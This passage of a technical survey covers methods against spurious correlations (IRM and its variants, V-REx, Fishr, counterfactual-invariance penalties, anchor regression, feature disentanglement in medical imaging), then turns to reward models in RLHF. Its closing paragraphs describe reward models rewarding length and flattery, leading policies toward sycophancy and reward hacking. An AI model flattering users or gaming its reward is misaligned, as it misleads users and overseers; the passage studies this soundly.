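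Another predictor always has the sign of X₁, but its output has size 0.956 when the two features agree and 0.294 when they don't. In both environments, the outputs are too large in the first case and too small in the second. These errors cancel, so no rescaling would lower the risk and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The training risks are 0.30 and 0.33, both below the invariant predictor's 0.36, so this predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective at any λ. If X₂ later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the risk rises to 0.76. This damages the model's confidence but not its accuracy, which stays at 90% because X₁ still determines the sign.

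Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, this kind of false solution exists only if X₁ mispredicts the label less than about 14.6% of the time. In Colored MNIST, digit shape mispredicts the label 25% of the time, so that benchmark would not reveal such a solution.

Large networks can remove the penalty more easily by memorising the training data. With squared error, the gradient in the penalty is the average of 2(f − y)f, where f is the model's output. If f equals y on every training example, the gradient is zero in every environment, whatever features the network used. The usual classification loss behaves similarly. If the network scores the correct class 10 units above the other on every example, the squared gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so even with λ = 10,000 the penalty adds only 0.002 to the objective. The penalty can therefore influence a large network only before it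 has fitted the training data, or if something else keeps it from fitting them.

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, mention two responses to IRM's limitations. Zhou and colleagues make the network sparse to prevent overfitting, and Lin and colleagues replace the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers.

### When the intended feature violates the condition

IRM can also reject the right feature. Suppose an animal's shape identifies cows and camels correctly 90% of the time in two countries, but cows make up half the pictures in one country and a fifth in the other. A cow-shaped animal is then a cow 90% of the time in the first country and 69% of the time in the second. The best classifier based on shape differs between the countries, so shape violates the IRM constraint even though cows look the same in both.

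Grunenwald and colleagues show that this difficulty arises generally when the label produces the features and the class proportions change. Balancing the classes removes the difficulty in training, but the proportions may still change after deployment. IRM may also have no stable relationship to find if a hidden cause affects the label more strongly in one environment than in another.

### V-REx and differences in noise

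The best-known alternative to the IRMv1 penalty is V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020. It penalises differences between the risks themselves:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big).$$

This penalty avoids the rescaling test and needs only the average loss in each environment. However, it relies on a stronger assumption than IRM, that the whole distribution of the label given the features, not only its average, is the same in every environment.

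The two-environment regression from the previous section violates that assumption because Y is noisier in one environment. A predictor that uses only the cause X₁ has risks of 10 and 20, while one that uses only the effect X₂ has a risk of 1 in both environments. The V-REx objective is therefore 15 + 25λ for the invariant predictor (X₁) and 1 for the shortcut (X₂).

X₂ alone is the only linear combination of the two features with equal risks in both environments. ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.9375, and raising λ pushes this weight towards 1, so the V-REx penalty makes the model rely more on the shortcut here.

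V-REx can also fail when there are too few training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with d_e environments or fewer and equal noise in the spurious features, some predictor that uses those features has a lower V-REx objective than the best invariant predictor, for any λ. The nonlinear construction also applies to V-REx, because its error rates can differ between training environments only on the fraction p of inputs outside the balls, so their variance is at most p²/4.

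### Other ways to compare environments

Another penalty, which Tang and Liu attribute to Chang and colleagues and call InvRat, compares each environment with the best result achievable there on the same features:

$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)-R^e(w_e\circ\Phi),$$

where w_e is a classifier fitted to environment e alone. High noise in an environment raises both terms and largely cancels. The price is an extra classifier for every environment during training.

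Gradient matching compares how the examples in each environment would change the model. Fishr, which Rame, Dancette and Cord introduced in 2021, uses the penalty

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2,$$

where v_e is the variance, across the examples in environment e, of the loss gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, and v̄ is the average of v_e over environments. Unlike IRMv1, it looks at the spread of the gradients and not only their average.

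The table shows these penalties for the regression, assuming normally distributed noise. For Fishr and InvRat, the classifier is a single scaling factor, as in IRMv1. The penalty in the last row is explained below.

| Quantity | X₁ alone (intended) | X₂ alone (shortcut) |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 15 | 1 |
| IRMv1 penalty, summed | 0 | 8 |
| V-REx penalty | 25 | 0 |
| InvRat penalty, summed | 0 | 0.07 |
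| Fishr penalty | 360,000 | 1,600 |
| Variance of the weighted risks | 25 | 0 |

Only IRMv1 and InvRat give the intended feature the smaller penalty. For InvRat the difference is small, so λ would have to exceed about 390 before the objective favoured X₁ over X₂. Fishr has the same problem as V-REx, because extra noise in Y also makes the gradients more variable.

### Weighted risk invariance

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) addresses a common reason for unequal risks, which is that the mix of cases differs between environments. For example, a model that uses only intended features might misdiagnose 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers at every hospital. Its error rate would be 14% at a hospital where 20% of patients smoke and 22% at one where 60% do. V-REx would penalise that gap, even though the model's error rate within each group is the same at both hospitals.

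Their method compares the risks after reweighting the patients:

$$\mathbb E_{e_i}[\alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell]=\mathbb E_{e_j}[\beta(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell],\qquad \alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_{e_i}(x_{\text{inv}})=\beta(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_{e_j}(x_{\text{inv}}).$$

Here x_inv stands for the intended features and p for their density in each environment. One choice is to weight each patient by how common that kind of patient is at the other hospital. Smokers then get a total weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 at both hospitals, and non-smokers get 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The weighted error is 0.068 at both, so the penalty falls to zero.

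For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove that any linear model whose weighted risks are equal across environments ignores the spurious features, provided there are more environments than spurious features and the environments vary enough. The method needs as many environments as IRM does in Rosenfeld and colleagues' result. The weights depend on the density of the intended features, which the method has yet to identify, so training alternates between estimating the densities and fitting the model. Wong and colleagues report better results than widely used alternatives when the intended features shift between environments.

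The proof for weighted risk invariance assumes that, given the intended features, the label is equally noisy in every environment. The two-environment regression violates this assumption because the risk of using X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, whatever the value of X₁. No reweighting can equalise these risks, so the method still favours the shortcut. It can correct for differences in the mix of cases, but not for differences in label noise, as when one hospital's records contain more errors.

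### Games and extrapolation

The IRM games of Ahuja and colleagues are a reply to the weakness of the rescaling test. Each environment e has its own classifier w^e, the model predicts with their average, and each classifier tries to minimise the risk in its own environment:

$$w^{\text{av}}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{q}w^q,\qquad w^e\in\arg\min_{w}R^e\Big(\tfrac{1}{E}\big[w+\textstyle\sum_{q\neq e}w^q\big]\circ\Phi\Big).$$

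The goal of training is an equilibrium, where no classifier can improve its own result by changing alone. If each classifier can move the average anywhere, the average at equilibrium must be optimal in every environment, which is the original IRM constraint. In the regression, a representation that keeps both features has no such equilibrium, because the best weight on X₂ differs between the environments.

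With too few environments, however, the shortcut satisfies the full constraint, so it's also an equilibrium of the game.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) aims to compensate for limited variety among the environments by adding synthetic shifts to the IRM penalty. A simple extrapolation that counts one environment twice and subtracts the other shows the benefit. If colour agrees with the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, counting the first twice gives an artificial environment with 70% agreement. In the regression, the same extrapolation combines the ERM predictor's gradients of +0.586 and −0.586 into 1.758, which makes the squared gradient nine times larger.

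This simple kind of extrapolation can only amplify an existing violation. If the gradient is zero in both real environments, any weighted combination of the two gradients is also zero, so extrapolation would not detect the false IRMv1 solution above or a network that had memorised its training data.

### What the text experiments add

On text, the choice of environments seems to matter more than the exact form of the penalty. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), as summarised by Grunenwald and colleagues, tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were naturally occurring genres of text, but it helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Peyrard and colleagues (2022) similarly found clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than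 on broad collections of text.

This fits the nine tests in the previous section, in which Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments around a known cue and IRMv1 beat ERM every time the cue reversed. Their further results show how much the size of that advantage varies with the set-up. The next table gives accuracy with a reversed cue when the label had generated the cue. The figures are averaged over cue strengths, and IRMv1 used λ = 100.

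| Training labels flipped | News: ERM | News: IRMv1 | Books: ERM | Books: IRMv1 | Films: ERM | Films: IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 73.3% | 41.2% | 67.6% | 51.6% | 68.5% |
| 10% | 64.5% | 78.2% | 24.8% | 67.1% | 35.0% | 71.6% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 80.2% | 11.2% | 67.2% | 14.9% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 30.9% | 80.5% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 7.5% | 73.8% |

Flipping labels weakens the link between the text and the label but leaves the cue as reliable as before. ERM therefore relies more on the cue, while IRMv1 performs about the same or better. With no flipped labels, ERM does better than IRMv1 on news articles. The main tests of this kind of cue flipped 20% of the labels, so they measure IRMv1's advantage under conditions that favour it.

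The results from Grunenwald and colleagues also call for caution because they chose λ by comparing accuracy on tests with the cue reversed, which a developer usually couldn't do for an unknown shortcut. Their results for cues with a hidden common cause also conflict. IRMv1 is ahead on all three datasets in the main comparison, but ERM is ahead at every noise level and every λ in the appendix. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

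In the experiments on biographies, where the cue was gender, the researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels. IRMv1 helped most when the professions were similar. Average accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% on the five closest pairs, such as physicians and nurses, and from 58.4% to 85.3% on the five most distant, such as rappers and nurses. ERM relies less on gender when the text separates the professions well. In a supplementary test with six professions and one training run, ERM reached 70.6% with the gender cue reversed, and only 25.6% of its answers followed the cue.

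The film reviews with actors' names show that a small average effect can hide a remaining dependence on the names. With λ = 100, a misleading name reduced accuracy by only 4.9 points on average. But Morgan Freeman's name in a negative review reduced it by 14.8 points, while Adam Sandler's name in a positive review raised it by 5.1. The model had kept its response to Freeman's name and partly reversed its response to Sandler's. At λ = 75, a misleading name had almost no effect on accuracy for positive reviews but still reduced it by 12.4 points for negative ones.

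The best λ also depended on how common the cue was. When a quarter of the training reviews contained one of the names, λ = 50 reduced the average effect of a misleading name from 29.1 to 11.5 points and increased overall test accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. When 10% did, λ = 10 gave the highest accuracy.

Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model, so these experiments don't test whether memorisation stops the penalty from working. In the book-review test with the label-generated cue, a linear classifier on 768 output features can't memorise 80,000 reviews when a fifth of them have flipped labels. The experiments also don't show whether IRMv1 can change what the language model represents, or only which of its existing features the classifier uses.

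### Invariant gradients in reasoning distillation

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies a related idea to *distillation*, in which a smaller language model learns from the output of a larger one. Here the output includes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The smaller model may learn to associate a method with the vocabulary of one subject, and then fail on the same problem in another subject.

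The four environments are mathematics, medicine, law and science. GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of each of 50,000 problems as a graph and wrote a version of the problem for each subject. All four versions should require the same reasoning.

For each set of four, training computes a separate gradient per subject. It then reduces the update to any parameter on which the subjects disagree:

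$$g_d=\bar g_d\,\exp(-\tau V_d),$$

where ḡ_d is the average gradient for parameter d, V_d its variance across subjects, and τ = 0.5. If the four gradients are all 2, the variance is zero and the update stays at 2. If they are 5, −1, 3 and 1, the average is still 2 but the variance is 5, and the update shrinks to 0.16. Ordinary training would treat the two parameters identically. A further step compresses the result so that it fits LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

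This method changes the training step rather than the objective. The factor is never exactly zero, so, leaving aside the compression, the update is zero only where the average gradient is zero. The method can therefore steer training towards a different solution, but it doesn't push training away from ERM's solutions once it reaches them. The size of the reduction also depends on the scale of the gradients. A variance of 1 reduces the update by 39%, but a variance of 0.01 reduces it by only 0.5%.

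The student was LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. On four reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem was 63.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.7% with IRM, 67.3% with V-REx and 71.2% with the best competing method. Cheng and colleagues report 77.0% for their own method, which took 4.6 hours per epoch of training, compared with 2.1 for standard LoRA training.

The controls, which cover three of the benchmarks, suggest that most of the gain came from the data:

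| Training | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% |
| Four-subject data, gradients simply averaged | 74.6% |
| Randomly grouped problems, with the gradient factor | 73.0% |
| Four-subject data, with the gradient factor | 78.8% |

The rewritten problems account for about 9.1 points of the improvement and the gradient factor for 4.1. Simple averaging on the four-subject data also beat the reported scores of IRM, V-REx and every other competing method on all three benchmarks. So either those methods used different training data, or they did worse than simple averaging on the same data. Either way, the gap between IRM and the new method does not isolate the effect of the gradient factor.

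Such an evaluation can easily go wrong if different versions of the same problem appear in both training and test data. In another control, this overlap raised accuracy by a further 10.3 points, more than twice the effect of the gradient factor, only because the student had already seen the same logical structure.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the student's internal representations varied between versions of a problem. The raw variance was 0.031 with their method and 0.142 with ordinary fine-tuning, but a model could also lower it by making all its internal values smaller. The student also transferred better between kinds of problem, but the benchmarks don't isolate or reverse a particular cue, so the improvement could come from less reliance on shortcuts or from more varied practice.

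## Penalties derived from an assumed causal graph

The penalties described so far find the spurious feature by comparing environments. If an analyst already knows what that feature is and how it came to correlate with the label, data from a single environment may be enough. In 2021 Veitch and colleagues showed how to turn this knowledge into a penalty.

### Counterfactual invariance

Let Z be an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the background of an animal picture, or the sentiment of a product review when we want to predict how many readers found it helpful. Write X(z) for the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

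$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should then leave the predicted helpfulness unchanged.

Ordinary data can't confirm this, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence they could test on ordinary data. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z doesn't affect, and the causal graph determines how that part relates to Z. In the three cases below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given".

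- *The label generates the input*, as when someone sets out to photograph a cow. The unaffected part is then related to Z only through the label, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- *The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to Z.* In the earlier example of book and clothing reviews, readers vote after reading the text, and the type of product is the common cause. The unaffected part, such as the clarity of the writing, has no link to Z, so f(X) ⊥ Z.
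- *The input causes the label, and someone selected the data on both the label and Z.* Selection links the unaffected part to Z through the label, so the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This case also requires that the rest of the input tells us nothing more about the label once we know Z and the unaffected part.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because they concern the distribution of predictions rather than the prediction for each input. If reversing the sentiment of reviews turned half of the high scores low and an equal number of low scores high, the distribution would stay the same even though many predictions had changed. The conditions can also miss a dependence on Z if the training data lack some values of Z, or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the input. Veitch and colleagues regard the gap between these conditions and counterfactual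 invariance as a fundamental limit of observational data.

### The penalty, and the cost of the wrong one

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues penalise the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions P and Q:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E\,k(a,a')+\mathbb E\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(a,b).$$

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ from Q. The function k scores the similarity of two values, for instance exp(−(a−b)²/2), which is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. With this k, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. For a yes/no attribute and a yes/no label, the two penalties are

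$$\text{marginal: } \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f\mid Z{=}0),\,P(f\mid Z{=}1)\big),$$

$$\text{conditional: } \sum_{y}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f\mid Z{=}0,Y{=}y),\,P(f\mid Z{=}1,Y{=}y)\big).$$

Training adds one of them to the usual loss with a weight λ.

The 1,000 animal pictures from the first section show why the choice matters. Cows make up 95% of the 500 pictures on grass and 5% of the 500 on sand. We assume that the label generated the pictures, and consider a rule that uses only shape and is right 90% of the time.

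| Pictures compared | Labelled "cow" on grass | Labelled "cow" on sand | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (marginal) | 86% | 14% | 0.41 |
| Cows only (conditional) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Camels only (conditional) | 10% | 10% | 0 |

This rule ignores the background, so the conditional penalty correctly does not apply to it. The marginal penalty does apply, because there are more cows on grass. A rule based only on shape can avoid the marginal penalty only by ignoring shape too, which reduces its accuracy to 50%.

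A rule that also uses the background can do slightly better, at 54%. For example, it can label animals by shape on grass, but on sand label every cow-shaped animal and 84% of camel-shaped animals as cows. The same animal can then get different labels on different backgrounds. So the wrong penalty removes legitimate signal and can also make the model depend on the background.

The opposite mistake is possible with helpful votes. Among reviews with many votes, a negative one is less likely to be a book review and so more likely to have received its votes for good writing. A predictor that uses only writing quality would therefore violate the conditional criterion, even though it is counterfactually invariant.

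Both penalties need a record of Z, or a proxy such as a star rating for sentiment, for the training examples. The conditional penalty also needs examples in which cue and label disagree, since without cows on sand it has nothing to compare with cows on grass. The marginal penalty does not need them in principle, but if Z and the label always agree, a prediction independent of Z is also independent of the label. A few disagreeing examples may not be enough in practice, because training estimates the penalty on small batches. A batch of 32 animal pictures would contain 0.8 cows on sand on average. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024.

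### Experiments with matching and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018. In the first test, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in clothing reviews and made the suffix correlate with the star rating, which was the label. Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the label generates the text and the conditional penalty is the right one. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the marginal penalty, the best figure was 2.8%, and achieving low sensitivity greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

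The next tests used real sentiment as Z. One task was to predict a review's helpfulness, where the text causes the label, and the other was to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing", where the label influences the text. The team made sentiment correlate with the label in both tasks, then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predictions changed. The matching penalty reduced the change in both tasks. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model *more* sensitive to the adjectives than using no penalty, the same kind of failure as in the cow example.

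In training, sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time. When it agreed 80% of the time at test, the unpenalised helpfulness model did worse than chance. In both tasks, models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy when the correlation changed, but were somewhat less accurate when it stayed the same.

The last experiment used MNLI, a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs with a known flaw: words such as "not" often accompany the label "contradiction". The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve it. Too much weight on the conditional penalty made the model give every input the same label, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

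### Several pictures of the same object

Recording Z may be impossible if nobody knows what the spurious feature is. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) instead use multiple images of the same object. Their graph assumes that the label and the object's identity determine the "core" features, while outside influences can also change the "style" features, such as lighting, pose or background. Under this assumption, two pictures of the same cow differ only in style, so the prediction shouldn't respond to the differences.

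Their penalty is the variance of the model's output within each set S_j of images with the same label and identity:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i,f_\theta(x_i))+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-\bar f_j\big)^2,$$

where f̄_j is the average output for the set and m the number of sets. If a model gives a cow a score of 3 on grass and −1 on sand, the variance for that cow is 4. An image with no partner forms a set of its own and adds nothing.

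Only a fraction of the images need to be grouped. In an artificial two-dimensional problem with 20,000 points, 500 grouped examples were enough to cut the error on shifted data from about 51% to almost zero. In a version that needed a curved boundary, the error fell from about 58% to almost zero. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that, for a linear model of style, the worst-case loss under a sufficiently heavy penalty approaches the best possible value as the amount of data grows, provided there are at least as many grouped examples as style dimensions.

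A variant of the penalty uses the standard deviation of the loss within each set. It has a direct link to the size of the shift it guards against. For small shifts, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sd}(\ell\mid Y,\mathrm{ID})\big],$$

where ξ is a squared measure of the shift relative to the natural variation in style. The appropriate λ is therefore √ξ, so guarding against shifts twice as large requires twice the weight. Since the future shift is unknown, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the largest λ that doesn't raise the validation loss considerably.

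The method doesn't require labels for the spurious feature, but the feature has to vary within the sets. If every photograph of a given cow shows it on grass, the penalty can't detect reliance on grass. With a yes/no cue, a useful pair must include an example where the cue and the label disagree. If the cue is continuous, like brightness, small differences between two ordinary pictures can be enough to reveal the direction to ignore.

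### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, set an explicit limit on the shifts that a linear model should withstand. The analyst supplies an *anchor* A, a variable such as the hospital or experimental batch, which may influence the other variables but which none of them influences. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the model's error, and P_A r the part of it that a linear function of A can predict. For a set of hospitals, this is the average error at each hospital. The objective is

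$$\min_b\ \mathbb E\big[(r-P_A r)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

In a linear causal model, the objective equals the worst-case squared error over all shifts v in the set

$$C^\gamma=\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb E[AA^\top]M^\top\},$$

where M describes how strongly the anchor moves each variable. Loosely, the guarantee covers shifts up to √γ times as large as those the anchor caused in training, and only in the same directions.

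Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor that is +1 or −1 and a hidden common cause H:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but H makes X look more predictive than that. Solving the objective gives a coefficient of (4+γ)/(2+γ). The table shows the expected squared error when an outside influence replaces A and shifts X by a fixed amount.

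| γ | Coefficient | Error, shift of 1 (as in training) | Error, shift of 2.24 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (remove the anchor's effect) | 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| ∞ (true causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With γ = 5, the coefficient minimises the worst-case error for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal coefficient is better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. If the hidden variable itself shifts, the causal coefficient may never be better. In a second example of this kind, it had a higher error than least squares at every shift strength.

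The anchor must be recorded for the training data but need not be for later data. No individual example has to contradict the shortcut, but the anchor must shift the features, much as environments must vary for invariant risk minimisation. The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions that were not seen across the training hospitals. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) extends the procedure to nonlinear predictors such as random forests and neural networks, but still assumes that the anchor and hidden variables act linearly.

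### Noise on suspicious latent dimensions

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, dispense with both labels for the spurious feature and disagreeing examples. They first compress each image into a short list of numbers z with a β-VAE, a network that learns to reconstruct images from such a list and is under pressure to store separate properties in separate numbers. Ideally, one number holds the colour of a digit and others hold its shape. The method then works as follows:

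1. For each number, compute v_j, the absolute correlation between its average value and the label.
2. Add random noise in proportion to v_j, giving z̄ = z + α·v⊙e, where e is standard normal noise and ⊙ multiplies element by element.
3. Train the classifier to predict correctly from z̄, with a further penalty on the squared difference between f(z) and f(z̄).

For small α, Pal and colleagues show that the classifier's objective is approximately

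$$\ell(f(z),y)+\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\left(\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\|_W^2+\frac12\sum_c g_c\frac{\partial^2 f_c}{\partial z_j^2}\right).$$

The derivatives ∂f/∂z_j make up the *Jacobian*, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to each number z_j. W is a weighting that depends on the curvature of the loss, and g_c is the gradient of the loss with respect to output c. In a coloured-digit test, the number that stored colour had a 0.72 correlation with the label. The objective penalises sensitivity to that number about 13 times as heavily as sensitivity to one with a 0.2 correlation.

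When colour agreed with the label in every training example, ordinary training scored 0% on digits with misleading colours, while this method scored 70.3%. When colour was uninformative in training, the method scored 69.9% and ordinary training 73.8%, so the penalty lowered the score when there was no shortcut. Adding equally strong noise to every number didn't help, and neither did the targeted noise when the β-VAE failed to separate colour from shape.

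Results on photographs were less consistent. With all disagreeing examples removed from training, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.5% to 58.9% on CelebA hair colour but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds, where the background is harder to isolate. With pretrained networks and the usual training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.3%, against 72.6% for ordinary training. Those runs selected the model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. On tissue slides from unseen hospitals, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

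The method assumes that the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the intended feature does. This assumption supplies the outside information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary. It fails in the version of Lin and colleagues' coloured-digit data where colour is both the stable feature and the better predictor. The noise would then fall mainly on colour, which the model should use.

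### A medical imaging benchmark

Researchers have also tried to separate the intended and spurious features within the representation itself, an approach known as *feature disentanglement*. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten variants on three datasets:

- handwritten digits, with the thickness of the stroke as the cue
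- chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs or not, with the patient's sex as the cue
- retinal scans showing deposits called drusen or not, with an artificial filter pattern as the cue

In training, 95% of images had the matching combination of label and cue. In the reversed test set, 5% did.

Most of the methods split the representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the cue, and penalise dependence between them. They measure dependence with distance correlation, a neural estimate of mutual information, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). An adversarial method instead trains a second classifier to predict the cue and adjusts the representation so that this classifier fails. Rebalancing shows the model rare combinations of diagnosis and cue more often. All of these methods need the cue's value for each training image.

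The table gives results on the reversed test as AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. The last column is the training time until convergence on one graphics processor.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Minutes, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 46% | 74% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% | 2 |
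| Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 93% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96% | 72% | 92% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 98% | 85% | 97% | 52 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 97% | 23 |
| MMD | 91% | 49% | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97% | 77% | 93% | 1 |

Rebalancing alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement on digits and X-rays. Adding distance correlation helped mainly on the retinal scans, where the results of rebalancing alone varied widely between runs. Mutual information did about as well but was slow, taking 501 minutes on the digits, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

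Veitch and colleagues' conditions may explain why distance correlation needed rebalancing. Müller and Berens assume that the disease and the cue both shape the image, so the diagnostic part should be independent of the cue *given the diagnosis*. Their penalties instead require unconditional independence, which conflicts with accuracy when diagnosis and cue agree 95% of the time. Rebalancing removes that correlation and therefore the conflict. This can't be the whole explanation, because mutual information worked well without rebalancing.

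The weak MMD results are not evidence against the penalty of Veitch and colleagues, because the benchmark uses MMD differently, to compare the distributions of the two parts of the representation. If both parts held identical values, this MMD would be zero even though each part completely determined the other.

Müller and Berens also tested whether a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the diagnostic part of the representation. Its accuracy was 67% after rebalancing and 54% after adding distance correlation, yet the AUROC on the reversed test was almost the same in both cases. A representation can evidently contain a cue that the final classifier hardly uses, which supports Pal and colleagues' decision to penalise sensitivity to the cue instead of removing information about it.

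How much all these methods helped depended on the strength of the correlation. On digits, they gained little up to a training correlation of 85%, but at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 points over ordinary training. On X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

### When the graph is wrong

Training doesn't reveal that a penalty comes from the wrong graph, because the model can drive the penalty to zero and still depend on the cue. This happens with the marginal penalty on the cow pictures. The right graph isn't always obvious. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen point out that the label causes the image when people photograph a requested object, but the image causes the label when someone labels an existing image. Two collections of similar cow photographs could therefore need different penalties.

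Veitch and colleagues reply that some such knowledge is unavoidable, and that their method needs relatively little of it. The analyst must know whether the text causes the label or the reverse, and whether a common cause or selection produced the correlation, but doesn't need to list every property of the text. They concede that the method discards more than it should if the unaffected part of the input shares a common cause with Z. It isn't clear how to apply it to more complicated tasks such as question answering.

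Even with the right graph, counterfactual invariance can exclude useful evidence. Suppose a phrase appears only in positive reviews of comedies. Any review containing it is positive, whichever collection the review comes from, but a predictor that must be invariant to genre can't use the phrase.

The most practical safeguard is probably to edit the cue in some inputs and see whether the predictions change, as Veitch and colleagues did to evaluate their models. Their adjective swaps exposed the mismatched penalty on the clothing task. Someone must be able to edit the cue convincingly, which is easier for a word than for a patient's sex in an X-ray.

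Another response is to learn the causal structure from data. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove that data from several environments can be used to identify the label's direct causes, even when the model receives only a nonlinear mixture of them. But their proof assumes that no unrecorded common causes link the variables, that the label depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, and that the hidden variables follow a particular family of distributions. These assumptions may be harder to judge than whether readers vote before or after reading a review.

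## Removing spurious cues from reward models

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model, the *policy*, to write answers that earn high rewards. A shortcut in the reward model can therefore change how the policy behaves, as well as make the rewards wrong.

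### How a reward model learns a cue

Developers usually build a reward model from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt x, in which annotators have marked one answer, y_w, as better than the other, y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the two rewards into the probability of that choice:

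$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The predicted probability that annotators prefer one answer over another is 50% if their rewards are equal and 95% if the first answer's reward is higher by 3. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where r is the reward, y_w is the preferred answer to prompt x, and y_l is the rejected one. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) for two-way classification. Any feature that differs between the two answers and predicts the annotators' choice can therefore raise the reward, whether or not it makes an answer better.

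Length is the best-known spurious cue. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) suggests that annotators may associate longer answers with thoroughness, and may favour answers that flatter them. Favouring flattery leads to *sycophancy*, agreement with the user regardless of the truth. Formatting can become a cue in the same way. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the labels contain these preferences.

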